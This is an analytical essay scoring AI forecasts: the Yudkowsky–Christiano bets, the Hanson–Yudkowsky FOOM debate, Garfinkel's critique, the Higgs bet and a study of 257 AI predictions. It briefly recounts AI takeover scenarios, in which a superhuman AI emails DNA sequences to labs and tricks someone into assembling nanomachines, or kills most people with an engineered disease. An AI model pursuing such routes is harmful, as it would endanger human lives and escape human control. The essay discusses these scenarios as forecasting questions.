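Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would fit his view better than Christiano's if it came before AI had much affected economic growth. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of such a proof before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the world had five years left and 65% if it had longer. He was confident mainly that the growth would not happen. On these rough figures, even a machine proof during ordinary growth would favour Yudkowsky's view by less than two to one.

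In a later exchange of comments, Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky leaned the other way. He worried, though, that chatbots might already have earned that much in China, and that self-driving cars might reach $10 billion through some restricted use that would miss the point. They did not take the question further.

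The remaining question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the IMO, to which Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. Yudkowsky won when AI did so in 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) explained beforehand why the result would reveal little about their deeper dispute. Christiano's claims were about steady progress in crowded and valuable fields, but few people had worked on machine theorem proving, it had little economic importance, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The two had also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk a more striking prediction, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

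Yudkowsky and Christiano explained the failure differently. Yudkowsky thought each of them saw the present world as confirming his own view, so both forecast the next few years by ordinary methods and got similar answers. Since Christiano was the one who thought progress was orderly, Yudkowsky wanted him to publish narrow predictions for others to attack. Christiano said they had got stuck at an earlier step, because Yudkowsky wasn't giving probabilities and so they couldn't check whether their forecasts agreed.

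Yudkowsky's defender pointed out that Yudkowsky had been willing to bet against a large enough collection of Christiano's predictions. Turner objected that this left Christiano taking all the risks while Yudkowsky judged him by a standard he had never stated. The defender has a point in general, since someone who expects disorder can fairly bet that a rival's precise forecasts will miss too often. But the two sides must first agree on how many misses are too many, and Yudkowsky did not propose a number.

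The IMO bet gives both Yudkowsky and Christiano some support. Once Yudkowsky had a well-defined question, he gave an estimate, and it differed from Christiano's, as Christiano had said it would. But the two estimates differed only by a factor of two, on a question far from the centre of the dispute, and their Riemann estimates were closer still.

### How scarcity distorts the evidence

When few predictions survive, how they survived matters a great deal. RHollerith recalled what Yudkowsky had said about Go at a party seventeen years earlier, and nobody knows what else Yudkowsky said about AI in the year of the party.

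Suppose that a forecaster with a good model is right in 60% of bold remarks and a guesser in 30%. If someone picks out a remark before the outcome is known and it comes true, the evidence favours the good model by two to one. Now suppose that people remember every hit but only one miss in five. Hits then make up 88% of the good forecaster's remembered remarks and 68% of the guesser's, so a remembered hit favours the good model by only about 1.3 to one. If people forget all the misses, every remembered remark from either forecaster is a hit, and a single hit is almost no evidence for the good model.

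A text that records many expectations at once largely avoids this problem, because the hits and misses survive together. In the 2021 conversations, for example, Christiano predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would fall behind other companies exposed to AI as competitors reduced its large markup. Yudkowsky made no counter-prediction. Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world, and readers can still find the remark because the participants published the whole exchange. The 2008 debate also preserves both men's mistakes and successes, so the whole debate is better evidence than any one passage that an admirer remembers.

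## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, claim by claim

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores a single document, the debate book, which also contains Yudkowsky's 2013 technical paper on takeoff. Scoring the whole text means counting misses as well as hits. Each debater's forecasts also serve as a baseline for the other's, since a forecast is hard to rate without knowing what someone else expected at the time.

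The reviewer mostly kept claims made more than once in the text, and judged each by whether later events would have surprised a reader of Hanson or a reader of Yudkowsky more. The reviewer skimmed the passages on the origin of life and the morality of taking over the world, and thought they were more likely to have missed a claim than to have badly misjudged one.

Commenting in 2008 on a list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, Hanson said that scoring them properly would require a probability for every item and someone else's forecast of the same items (p. 224; page numbers here refer to the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky). Their debate includes rival forecasts but hardly any probabilities, so the verdicts below rest on judgement.

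### Cyc, and machines that read

Cyc is a database of everyday facts that Douglas Lenat's team began entering by hand in the 1980s. It stores a fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" as a link between two symbols, and a program draws logical conclusions from millions of such links. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little.

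Hanson found this plausible. He praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" (p. 227) and said that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge" (p. 228). He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless string and seeing what the program could still do. He said the chess program Deep Blue would play as before, while Cyc would keep only a little counting and logic. Hanson replied that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a terrible test of the knowledge that conversation needs (p. 229).

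The reviewer gives this claim to Yudkowsky without hesitation. Cyc's company advertises 25 million axioms and still seems to have customers, but no leading AI system needs anything from it. By 2011, Hanson had retreated slightly, allowing that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format (p. 497). People can audit Cyc's reasoning in a way that they can't audit a neural network's, which is a reason to buy it for some purposes but doesn't support the expectation that other AI projects would build on it.

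Hanson also predicted, more specifically, that AIs able to parse and use Cyc should be "feasible well before" AIs able to do the same with random human writings. Zack M. Davis quotes this prediction in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. The book's chapter on Cyc, which prints only some of the original blog comments, omits it, so anyone who scores the book alone will miss it.

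Davis considers the prediction clearly false, and it is probably the most obvious failure on either side, because it names two events and their order. Language models learn from enormous quantities of ordinary human writing, and no earlier generation of capable systems learned from Cyc. Cyc's own inference program arguably "used" Cyc in 2008, but if that counts, the prediction had already come true when Hanson made it. Davis adds that language models are also evidence against Hanson's remark that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

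Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would fail, but he did not expect its successor to be a large neural network trained on text. One commenter who thought Yudkowsky did better in the debate overall still listed his dismissal of simple, scaled-up neural networks among his major mistakes.

### AI before brain emulation

Hanson thought ems were slightly more likely than hand-programmed AI to come first (p. 26), while Yudkowsky expected AI first. The reviewer finds Yudkowsky's position far more accurate but counts this only slightly in his favour, because both men spread their expectations over many decades. Yudkowsky summarised his own timeline as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either" (p. 682). Christiano wrote in 2022 that nobody could settle the question yet, but that "the writing is on the wall".

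The gap between AI and brain emulation has since widened. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map is still some way short of a working emulation. AI agents have begun to settle open mathematical questions. Hanson loses on this claim, but only narrowly, because he put the chance of ems coming first only a little above even.

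### Sharing what a system has learned

A takeoff would be more local if one AI's gains stayed with that AI, and Yudkowsky thought they mostly would. Every project he saw at AI conferences had its own architecture, and nobody could buy learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. Even two AIs of the same design would form different concepts of an apple if they learned about apples separately, and their thoughts would in effect be "written in a different language" (p. 278). He expected sharing to get harder at first as AIs became more sophisticated, and was not sure that they would get past that stage before takeoff (p. 280).

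Hanson replied that AI designs would converge, as car designs had (pp. 339–340). He wrote that visionaries take incompatible approaches, but that commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources.

The reviewer considers Hanson the clear winner. AI has converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. Engineers routinely reuse one network's learned representations for a new task, and they can attach a language model to an image model without enormous difficulty. They can also merge some models by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

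Several commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* contested this. One would have scored the claim for Yudkowsky, arguing that companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch and throw away what the old ones learned, which is very surprising under Hanson's model. Another thought it nearly impossible to improve one language model by giving it access to another's internal representations.

Defenders of the verdict pointed to averaging, which also works for language models if they share a starting point and their early training. They also mentioned distillation, in which engineers train one model on another's output. Hobbyists were already improving Meta's LLaMA with text written by GPT-4. The sceptic answered that needing a shared starting point is a large obstacle, since it rules out most pairs of large language models.

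The hobbyists' method has since become standard. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at mathematics. This transferred R1's skill to other companies' models at a small fraction of the original cost. But the skill was transferred as text, and the internal concepts of separately trained models are still largely incompatible, as Yudkowsky expected. The claim mattered for what it implied about local growth, and there Hanson still did better, because a follower can copy much of what a leader's model has learned if the leader lets people use the model.

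### Whether improvements carry over

Yudkowsky thought the same barriers would apply to improvements in an AI's thinking methods. He argued that an AI could more easily change its own source code than sell the change to another AI running on different code. By 2013 he conceded that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques (p. 663), but he kept his general position. Hanson expected improvements to spread as designs became more alike.

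The reviewer calls Hanson's position "entirely correct" because a better transformer helps with speech, language and images, and better chips help everybody. One commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky. On their interpretation, the "source code" that matters is the weights inside a trained network, and the small adjustments that improve one network are useless to another.

Yudkowsky's wording partly supports the commenter, because he was discussing what an AI would do to itself. But his argument also depended on AI projects continuing to have "completely incommensurable architectures", and they have not. His conclusion might still be true of some future AI that rewrites itself in ways nobody else can use, though his reason for expecting this no longer holds. So far, people find most of the improvements, and others can read about and apply them.

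### Algorithms against computing power

Yudkowsky ranked the quality of minds above their speed and size, and those above their number (p. 601). He expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" in an intelligence explosion (p. 627). He thought algorithms almost certainly accounted for most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees, so we could learn very little from brain size (p. 613). He didn't rule out a large agency running its AI on huge amounts of hardware, but found that case hard to analyse because he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms (p. 628). Hanson wrote less about hardware, but he said that new architecture deserved only small credit for recent successes, and that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources" (p. 497).

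The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky was "quite wrong" about this, and it may be the central trend of the period. Modern AI is usually dated from 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet won a major contest. Its main components were already known, but its designers added code that ran on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in about a week. From then until 2020, the computation used in large training runs doubled roughly every six months, which would have extremely surprised a reader who had believed Yudkowsky.

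The dissenters ask whether the field was short of chips or ideas. One of them imagines sending one or the other back to 2008. In this dissenter's view, researchers given today's chips but none of today's ideas would have needed many years to reach GPT-3, while researchers given the recipe for GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, could have had it working in under a year. The reviewer conceded that they too would rather receive the paper on transformers than the chips.

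The arithmetic supports the dissenter's claim but gives Yudkowsky's position little support. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could do about 10¹⁵ a second, so the training would have taken it nearly six months at perfect efficiency. With the right ideas, people could have built a language model in 2008, but training even a weak one would have required the world's best computer.

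According to another comment, better algorithms cut the computation needed for AlexNet's level of performance by an estimated factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore supplied about 30% of the combined gain. But much of the growth in computation came from higher spending on each run, and algorithms improved by a larger factor than the price of computation fell over the same years. One critic objects that the factor of 44 comes from a single task and is weak evidence about software in general. For computer vision, a commenter cites estimates that physical computation grew about fourfold a year while better methods cut the computation required by a factor of 1.3 to 10 a year, a range wide enough to support either side.

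Another defence of Yudkowsky distinguishes training a network from running it. Training a good network takes a supercomputer, but a laptop can run some of them afterwards, which fits his idea that thinking itself takes little computing power. The reviewer replied that the models a laptop could run in 2023 were much worse than the big ones and couldn't keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had said a 2008 desktop could run a human-level mind.

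I would score this claim in two parts. Yudkowsky's view that huge hardware is unnecessary has failed so far, and AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. His view that algorithms matter a lot has held up reasonably well. It also bears more directly on foom, because an AI can install a better algorithm at once but has to wait for new chips.

### The value of human-made content

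Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that humans overtook species with a head start of millions of years because of human brain architecture (p. 448). Hanson argued that if a group of humans had better brains but were isolated in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much accumulated culture (p. 449).

The reviewer declines to name a winner. AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky later cited, favours him a little because it learned Go without human games. Language models favour Hanson because they learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on the data, more than it credits for the architecture. The reviewer also notes that DeepMind's StarCraft program needed human games to get started, but wrongly says the same of OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2, which learned by playing against itself.

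One commenter would have given this claim to Hanson, arguing that the most useful systems of 2023 relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly produced no new knowledge. The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened the second half of that argument. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, shows how both positions can be partly right. Its developers trained it by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without human-written solutions to imitate, and its mathematics improved greatly. But they started from a model already trained on trillions of words. Human content seems to have been necessary for reaching a useful level and less necessary for going further. This doesn't clearly settle the claim for either man, because they argued about how much content matters without specifying the stage.

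### A few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of 2011 from human-level AI (p. 445), and said perhaps only one or two of them would be important (p. 450). Hanson thought insights probably followed something like a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope (p. 144). He also thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well, from a large community of builders and users (p. 10).

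The reviewer leans towards Hanson on this claim but lists it among those that are hard to call. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter thought this was confused, arguing that the key idea of the transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using much more computation. The commenter added that the first system to reach a new level is often full of hacks that later developers remove. They were willing to bet that within two or three years a system with extremely simple code would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency, with at most two new ideas separating it from GPT-3.

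In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which matched GPT-4 with far less training computation. Its designers combined a network that activates only some of its parts for each word, a compressed form of memory, lower-precision arithmetic and several other changes. So the commenter was right about efficiency but wrong about simplicity, at least in this instance. Hanson would have expected a list of changes like this one. A supporter of Yudkowsky might answer that training models to reason by trial and error was one large insight and mattered more than the rest.

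When pressed, the reviewer separated several questions that the debate had treated as one. They thought Hanson was right that many people in different places and times would make the improvements. They leaned towards Yudkowsky on whether the final AI would have an elegant architecture, but didn't know quite what "elegant" meant. They were unsure whether anyone can tell a deep insight from a clever hack before seeing the results. In LessWrong's later vote on the posts of 2023, one reader suggested that if people still seriously disagree about how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it may have been astrology. That seems harsh for most of the debate but about right for "ten insights", because neither man said what would count as an insight.

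### A small team or a large industry

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* has no separate verdict on whether a small team could build the decisive AI, although this question is more central to the dispute than Cyc. Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors for millions to develop tools that improve one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements to itself, and then suddenly enter and dominate most industries (p. 4). Hanson could not recall a small team ever suddenly gaining power this way. Yudkowsky commented that he would be suspicious of an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because its founders would not be acting as if they believed their own plan (p. 5).

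Hanson then listed factors that make the winner's lead larger or smaller (pp. 12–13). A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins help a firm win again. It shrinks when information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms need inputs from each other. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work (p. 15). He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

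By 2022 AI projects cost billions, and Christiano wrote in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that nine people taking over the world looked even more "improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008. The question was now whether a company could quickly grow from $10 trillion to $300 trillion, the figure he used for a company as big as the world. The commenter habryka, who helps build LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and that small software teams quite often beat teams of a thousand. Christiano replied that probably fewer than ten people had made each model, but that neither came close to taking over the world and newer projects were bigger.

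Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's list of contributors, and habryka called this "definitely counterevidence". He said he had already moved away from his hypothesis over the previous year, though he still expected many small groups to be less than a year behind the leaders. Everything since the debate has favoured Hanson on this claim, but it isn't settled, because Yudkowsky was describing whoever builds the final system, and a small group could in theory still overtake the rest.

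### Christiano's verdicts

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's 2008 view was better overall than Hanson's, even though Christiano is a gradualist and might be expected to side with Hanson. He considers Yudkowsky the clear winner on how optimistic to be about AI progress. On whether engineers would build general systems or many specialised ones, he thinks Yudkowsky looks unusually good and Hanson looks typical.

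But he denies that Yudkowsky has "an unambiguous upper hand". Besides the small team, he also counts against Yudkowsky the idea that somebody could find a far more efficient way of building AI than everyone else, because results depended increasingly on scale and engineering. He also thought events were going against the view that AI would pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance.

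Christiano's strongest criticism is of Hanson's timeline of about 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years and whether progress was speeding up, then extrapolated from their answers. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy-making, said 5%, which at a constant rate would mean 400 years to cover the whole distance. Christiano gave OpenAI's 2022 model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell uses, and it solved nine.

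A commenter on the 2023 review divides the credit in much the same way, with Yudkowsky obviously ahead on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson ahead on the importance of computing power, massive investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world.

The reviewer and Christiano disagree about the overall winner mainly because they counted different things. The reviewer found no clear statement in the book that simple architectures would generalise well, and thought neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had committed to a narrow timeline. Leaving those subjects out removes much of Yudkowsky's best evidence.

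This also weakens the reviewer's lesson about method. Hanson argued for relying on abstractions that have already yielded successful predictions, chiefly those of economics, and the reviewer thinks the debate supports him. His economic reasoning about convergence and shared improvements did work well. But Hanson also favoured established methods when he extrapolated a timeline from expert surveys, and that timeline now looks far too long. The debate therefore supports trusting economics about how an industry organises itself, and perhaps not much more.

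One commenter rejected almost every verdict, arguing that language models were no step towards AGI because they could not reason or set goals. If that were true, the success of large neural networks would not be evidence of who understood AI better. This was a minority view in 2023, and the mathematical work of 2026 has made it very hard to defend.

### The fast, local jump

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about these intermediate claims because each bears on whether one AI will jump far ahead of everything else within weeks. None of the claims settles that question, so Hanson could be right about all of them and still be wrong about the jump.

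Some direct evidence now exists on the feedback loop that Yudkowsky's argument depends on. The independent evaluator METR (November 2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up, with some uncertainty, to AI's help with the research. OpenAI (November 2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that, of the research tasks its agents were given that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

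AI is therefore speeding up its own development, as Yudkowsky said it would. The evidence fits the version of his model in which programmers spend years pushing an AI towards a critical point, but fits poorly with the scenario in which a "brain in a box in a basement" surprises everyone. The acceleration is large, but outsiders can measure it as it happens, and it depends on big companies with a lot of hardware.

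One version of Hanson's model is also still consistent with the evidence. He wrote that sets of tools sometimes improve one another in "storms", and that three such storms had substantially changed the growth of the world economy (pp. 3–4). The uneven gains in AI across many kinds of task, at more than one company, look like the start of a fourth, but they do not fit his expectation that human-level AI was centuries away.

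The question of locality remains open. In 2022 Christiano said a team made three times as productive by an AI coding tool would be more like Hanson's story than Yudkowsky's, particularly since companies were selling such tools to everyone. That argument is weaker if a company keeps its best systems for its own research, as UberTool planned to do. If one company's lead over its rivals grew quickly as its AI took over more of the research, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky. It would favour Hanson if rivals sped up together and kept copying each other.

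People disagree even about what a local jump means. Christiano pictured sped-up economic growth inside a laboratory, and cited Yudkowsky's talk of an AI that rapidly builds molecular nanotechnology. habryka worried more about an AI that kills most people with a cheap engineered disease and rebuilds afterwards. That would never show up as a company growing to $300 trillion, so a reader who waits for explosive revenue might miss it. Christiano's reading is closer to the debate, where Yudkowsky defined foom by the technology an AI could deliver (p. 235).

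The table gives the reviewer's verdict on each claim where there is one.

| Claim | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | Verdict | Degree of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Nearly worthless for AI | A promising base that others would import | Yudkowsky | Very low |
| Using Cyc before ordinary writing | Cyc would not lead to real knowledge | Cyc first, by a wide margin | Not in the review; Davis says Hanson was wrong | Low |
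| AI or ems first | AI | Ems, by a slight margin | Yudkowsky, but a small point | Low, though formally open |
| Sharing learned content | Hard, and harder as AIs advance | Easier as designs converge | Hanson | High |
| Improvements carrying over | Mostly stay with one AI | Spread between projects | Hanson | Moderate; depends on what "source code" means |
| Algorithms or computing power | Algorithms dominate; modest hardware is enough | Hardware and content matter most | Hanson | Moderate |
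| Human-made content | Good architecture can replace most of it | Essential | No winner | High |
| Number of insights | About ten, perhaps one or two important | A few large and thousands small | Leans to Hanson | High |
| Who builds it | A small team | A large industry | Not in the review; Christiano favours Hanson | Moderate; the final system does not exist yet |
| Fast, local jump | Yes, in weeks or hours | No, growth spreads widely | Unresolved | Complete |

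## Choosing which predictions to count

The debate book contains only a small part of what Yudkowsky and Hanson predicted, and most arguments about Yudkowsky's record draw on other material. Two reviewers who collect different statements can reach opposite verdicts on his record even if both judge every statement correctly.

### A list selected for misses

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel listed six examples, which he labeled "cherry-picked" in the heading. He thought two were fairly clear failures. Three others, including the 2008 debate, depend on how a reader judges later events and arguments. The sixth is that Yudkowsky had not publicly acknowledged the other five.

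The first clear failure is a prediction about nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, in an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty. He wrote that Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, was giving a rough date of 2013, and that his own guess was "no later than 2010". He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse the technology on purpose. *The Plan to Singularity*, another of his early texts, presents AI as something to develop before nanotechnology wipes out humanity.

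Garfinkel summarises this as a prediction of extinction by default. The quoted passage gives a date for the technology but none for extinction, which Yudkowsky hoped a superintelligence would arrive in time to prevent. The date was wrong however the passage is read. Drexler, the specialist, predicted a date only three years after Yudkowsky's, which was also wrong, so a reader in 1999 who trusted him would have been almost as wrong.

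The second failure dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky expected his own small team at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010. The institute also started a programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. Garfinkel had the impression that this technical work had not held up, but he admitted that he hadn't properly read some of it. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in his post.

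Garfinkel agrees that picking examples selectively is normally bad practice, even when the writer admits to it. He defends it here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often pointed to his own successes.

This defence works against a claim of consistently superior foresight, which a few large misses are enough to refute. But a list of misses can't show how often someone is wrong. If one forecaster gets 30 of 40 bold claims right and another gets only 10 of 40 right, a critic could list six misses from either record. Garfinkel's examples therefore give stronger support to his conclusion that Yudkowsky's record is mixed than to his conclusion that Yudkowsky tends towards overconfidence, which also depends on the claims Garfinkel left out.

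One objection is that both clear failures predate 2003, and Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before then. Garfinkel replies that, as he reads the disavowal, Yudkowsky was explaining why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI and did not discuss his bad forecasts. Garfinkel also cites a text, which he dates to 2005 at the latest, in which Yudkowsky still thought a few brilliant people could build general AI using the institute's theory.

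Garfinkel's main reply is that he expects people in their early twenties to keep their styles of thinking even as the quality of their work improves. Yudkowsky had already thought a great deal about nanotechnology, and his forecast closely resembled his current view of AI, since in both cases he was unusually confident that an emerging technology would soon bring disaster. Garfinkel's expectation is plausible, and it can be tested by checking whether the same style of thinking appears in Yudkowsky's predictions after 2003.

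### What else Yudkowsky predicted from 2008 to 2015

Nobody seems to have compiled a complete list of Yudkowsky's predictions. When a LessWrong user asked in 2012 whether one existed, the only answer was a joke. Readers can still find several datable claims from 2008 to 2015 outside the debate with Hanson, and their original wording often affects how much they should count.

In November 2009 Yudkowsky predicted on LessWrong that the Higgs boson, which physicists' standard theory needed to explain why other particles have mass, "will not be showing up". He did not think modern physics was sound enough to predict an undetected field of this kind. Rolf Andreassen, a particle physicist, offered him a $25 bet at even odds and wrote the rules. Andreassen would win if the 2014 edition of the *Review of Particle Physics* reported a signal at five sigma, the usual threshold for a discovery, and the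 bet was off if the new collider at CERN never ran. Physicists announced the discovery in July 2012, and LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists the bet as resolved against Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's bet about the Higgs boson is the best-formed prediction in the period, with a date, a clear losing outcome and a rival who took the other side. In *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson*, a 2012 discussion, one participant argued that the bet hardly counts against Yudkowsky because physics is not his speciality and he bet only at even odds. Stephen Hawking also bet on the losing side, and *Hawking on the Higgs* (2012) records his remark that he had just lost $100 to Gordon Kane of the University of Michigan.

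Yudkowsky's bet at even odds implies that he gave the discovery at most a 50% chance. If a typical particle physicist gave it 90%, the result favours the physicist by at least 1.8 to one, which is modest. The 90% is a guess, but a scorer could look for a better estimate in prices from Intrade, a prediction market. Universe Today's *The LHC Will Discover the Higgs. Wanna Bet?* reported in 2009 that people could already trade on the discovery there. Andreassen's side of the bet doesn't help with the estimate, because he called it more of a hedge than a belief in the Higgs.

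Yudkowsky's miss is more relevant than the odds suggest because of the reason he gave for his bet. He was judging whether outsiders should trust a scientific field's consensus, as he does when he rejects what most AI researchers believe, which is why Christiano later cited the bet. When Yudkowsky lost, he conceded promptly, congratulated physicists on understanding nature better than he had thought, and said he had also become more confident in dark matter and dark energy.

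**The other registered bets.** The second bet he lost was a long shot, at twenty to one, that his Harry Potter novel would win a Hugo award by 2017. Another, about whether human life will still take its present form, runs until 2112. In 2008 he accepted $10 from a user called Unknown in return for a promise to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world survives. He breaks even if the chance of having to pay is 1%. Taking the bet doesn't necessarily imply that he was nearly certain of doom, because he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such an AI.

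**Protein folding.** Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), describes how a superhuman AI might gain physical power. The AI would first work out how proteins fold, so that it could design DNA that codes for proteins with particular functions. It would then email the sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and trick or pay someone to mix the vials they sent back. The mixture would form a primitive machine that could build better ones, perhaps within a week of the AI solving the folding problem.

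Yudkowsky later said he had been on record since 2008 as expecting superintelligences to solve protein folding. He recalled that people had doubted the problem was solvable, and said AlphaFold 2 then solved it "far below the level of superintelligence".

The chapter gives no date and doesn't cover what less capable AI could do. The AI it imagines also has to do more than AlphaFold 2 did in 2020, because it has to design new proteins that work together. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a given protein, partly by comparing it with related proteins in other species. When a commenter pointed out this reliance on related proteins, Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaFold 2 had not solved the design problem. In another respect, AlphaFold 2 did more than his argument required. It works on natural proteins, whereas by his account he had argued in 2008 only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins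 that fold predictably.

The bioengineer Russ Altman told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that AlphaFold works most of the time but that users need to check the result. He added that many sceptics had wrongly thought computational prediction could never be this good. Yudkowsky deserves credit relative to those sceptics, but not for the timing or for foreseeing that a specialised program would be enough.

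The same chapter contains a passage on neural networks that critics could count as a failed prediction. Yudkowsky compared the wishful thinking of some early AI researchers to alchemy. They had believed that a layered neural network trained by backpropagation, the method behind nearly all current AI, would be "intelligent", but they could not say why. He was criticising their reasons and did not predict that such networks would fail.

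Shortly afterwards he warned that researchers might create AI by accumulating working algorithms, without deeply understanding how the combined system works. This is a fair description of large language models, and an admirer could count it as a hit. Anyone scoring the whole chapter must include both passages, along with his statement that sharp jumps in intelligence "constitute the dominant probability". This last prediction, which puts the chance of such jumps above 50%, remains undecided.

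Yudkowsky looks considerably better judged by the period from 2008 to 2015 than by Garfinkel's list. Outside the debate, that period contains no failure as large as his prediction of nanotechnology by 2010, which supports the objection that his early misses are unrepresentative. But his Higgs prediction fits the habit Garfinkel described, since it was a confident bet against people who knew more. Too few claims have been settled for either side to prove much about how his judgement changed.

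### A population of forecasters

Studying one person's statements, however carefully, cannot show whether other people would have done better. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, examined a whole population instead. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had gathered by searching the literature. They divided the predictions into four types:

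- **Timelines and outcomes** say when AI will reach a milestone. Alan Turing, for example, predicted in 1950 that machines would have some success at his test by 2000.
- **Scenarios** say what will follow if certain conditions hold. Hanson predicted in 1994 that a human-level AI that was cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment.
- **Plans** say that a particular method will work if someone tries it, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it.
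- **Issues and metastatements** describe obstacles or make claims about the whole field, such as the physicist David Deutsch's view that AI needs a new understanding of how knowledge works.

Yudkowsky's protein-folding passage is a scenario, so a study of dates would leave it out. Armstrong and Sotala analysed only the 95 predictions that gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each to a single year for the arrival of human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median when several experts answered together. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date without adjusting it.

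The resulting dates disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more. They showed some clustering, with 21 of 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of 33 labelled "non-expert" putting AI 16 to 25 years away. There was little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

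They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", as opposed to a model, an argument or something else. An expert who gave reasons could therefore end up among the non-experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, and Armstrong supplied new figures using a better division:

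| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Expecting AI within 25 years was ordinary among researchers on general AI but fairly unusual among other AI researchers, though Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. Whether Yudkowsky's expectations were extreme therefore depends on which group a reviewer compares him with.

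The comparison with failed predictions has a different weakness. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so the only timeline predictions that could be settled by then were those whose dates were too early. Someone who said in 1970 that AI was a century away could not yet have been wrong. The 15 failures therefore had to be short-range predictions, and their resemblance to later short-range predictions is weak evidence about whether the later ones will fail too.

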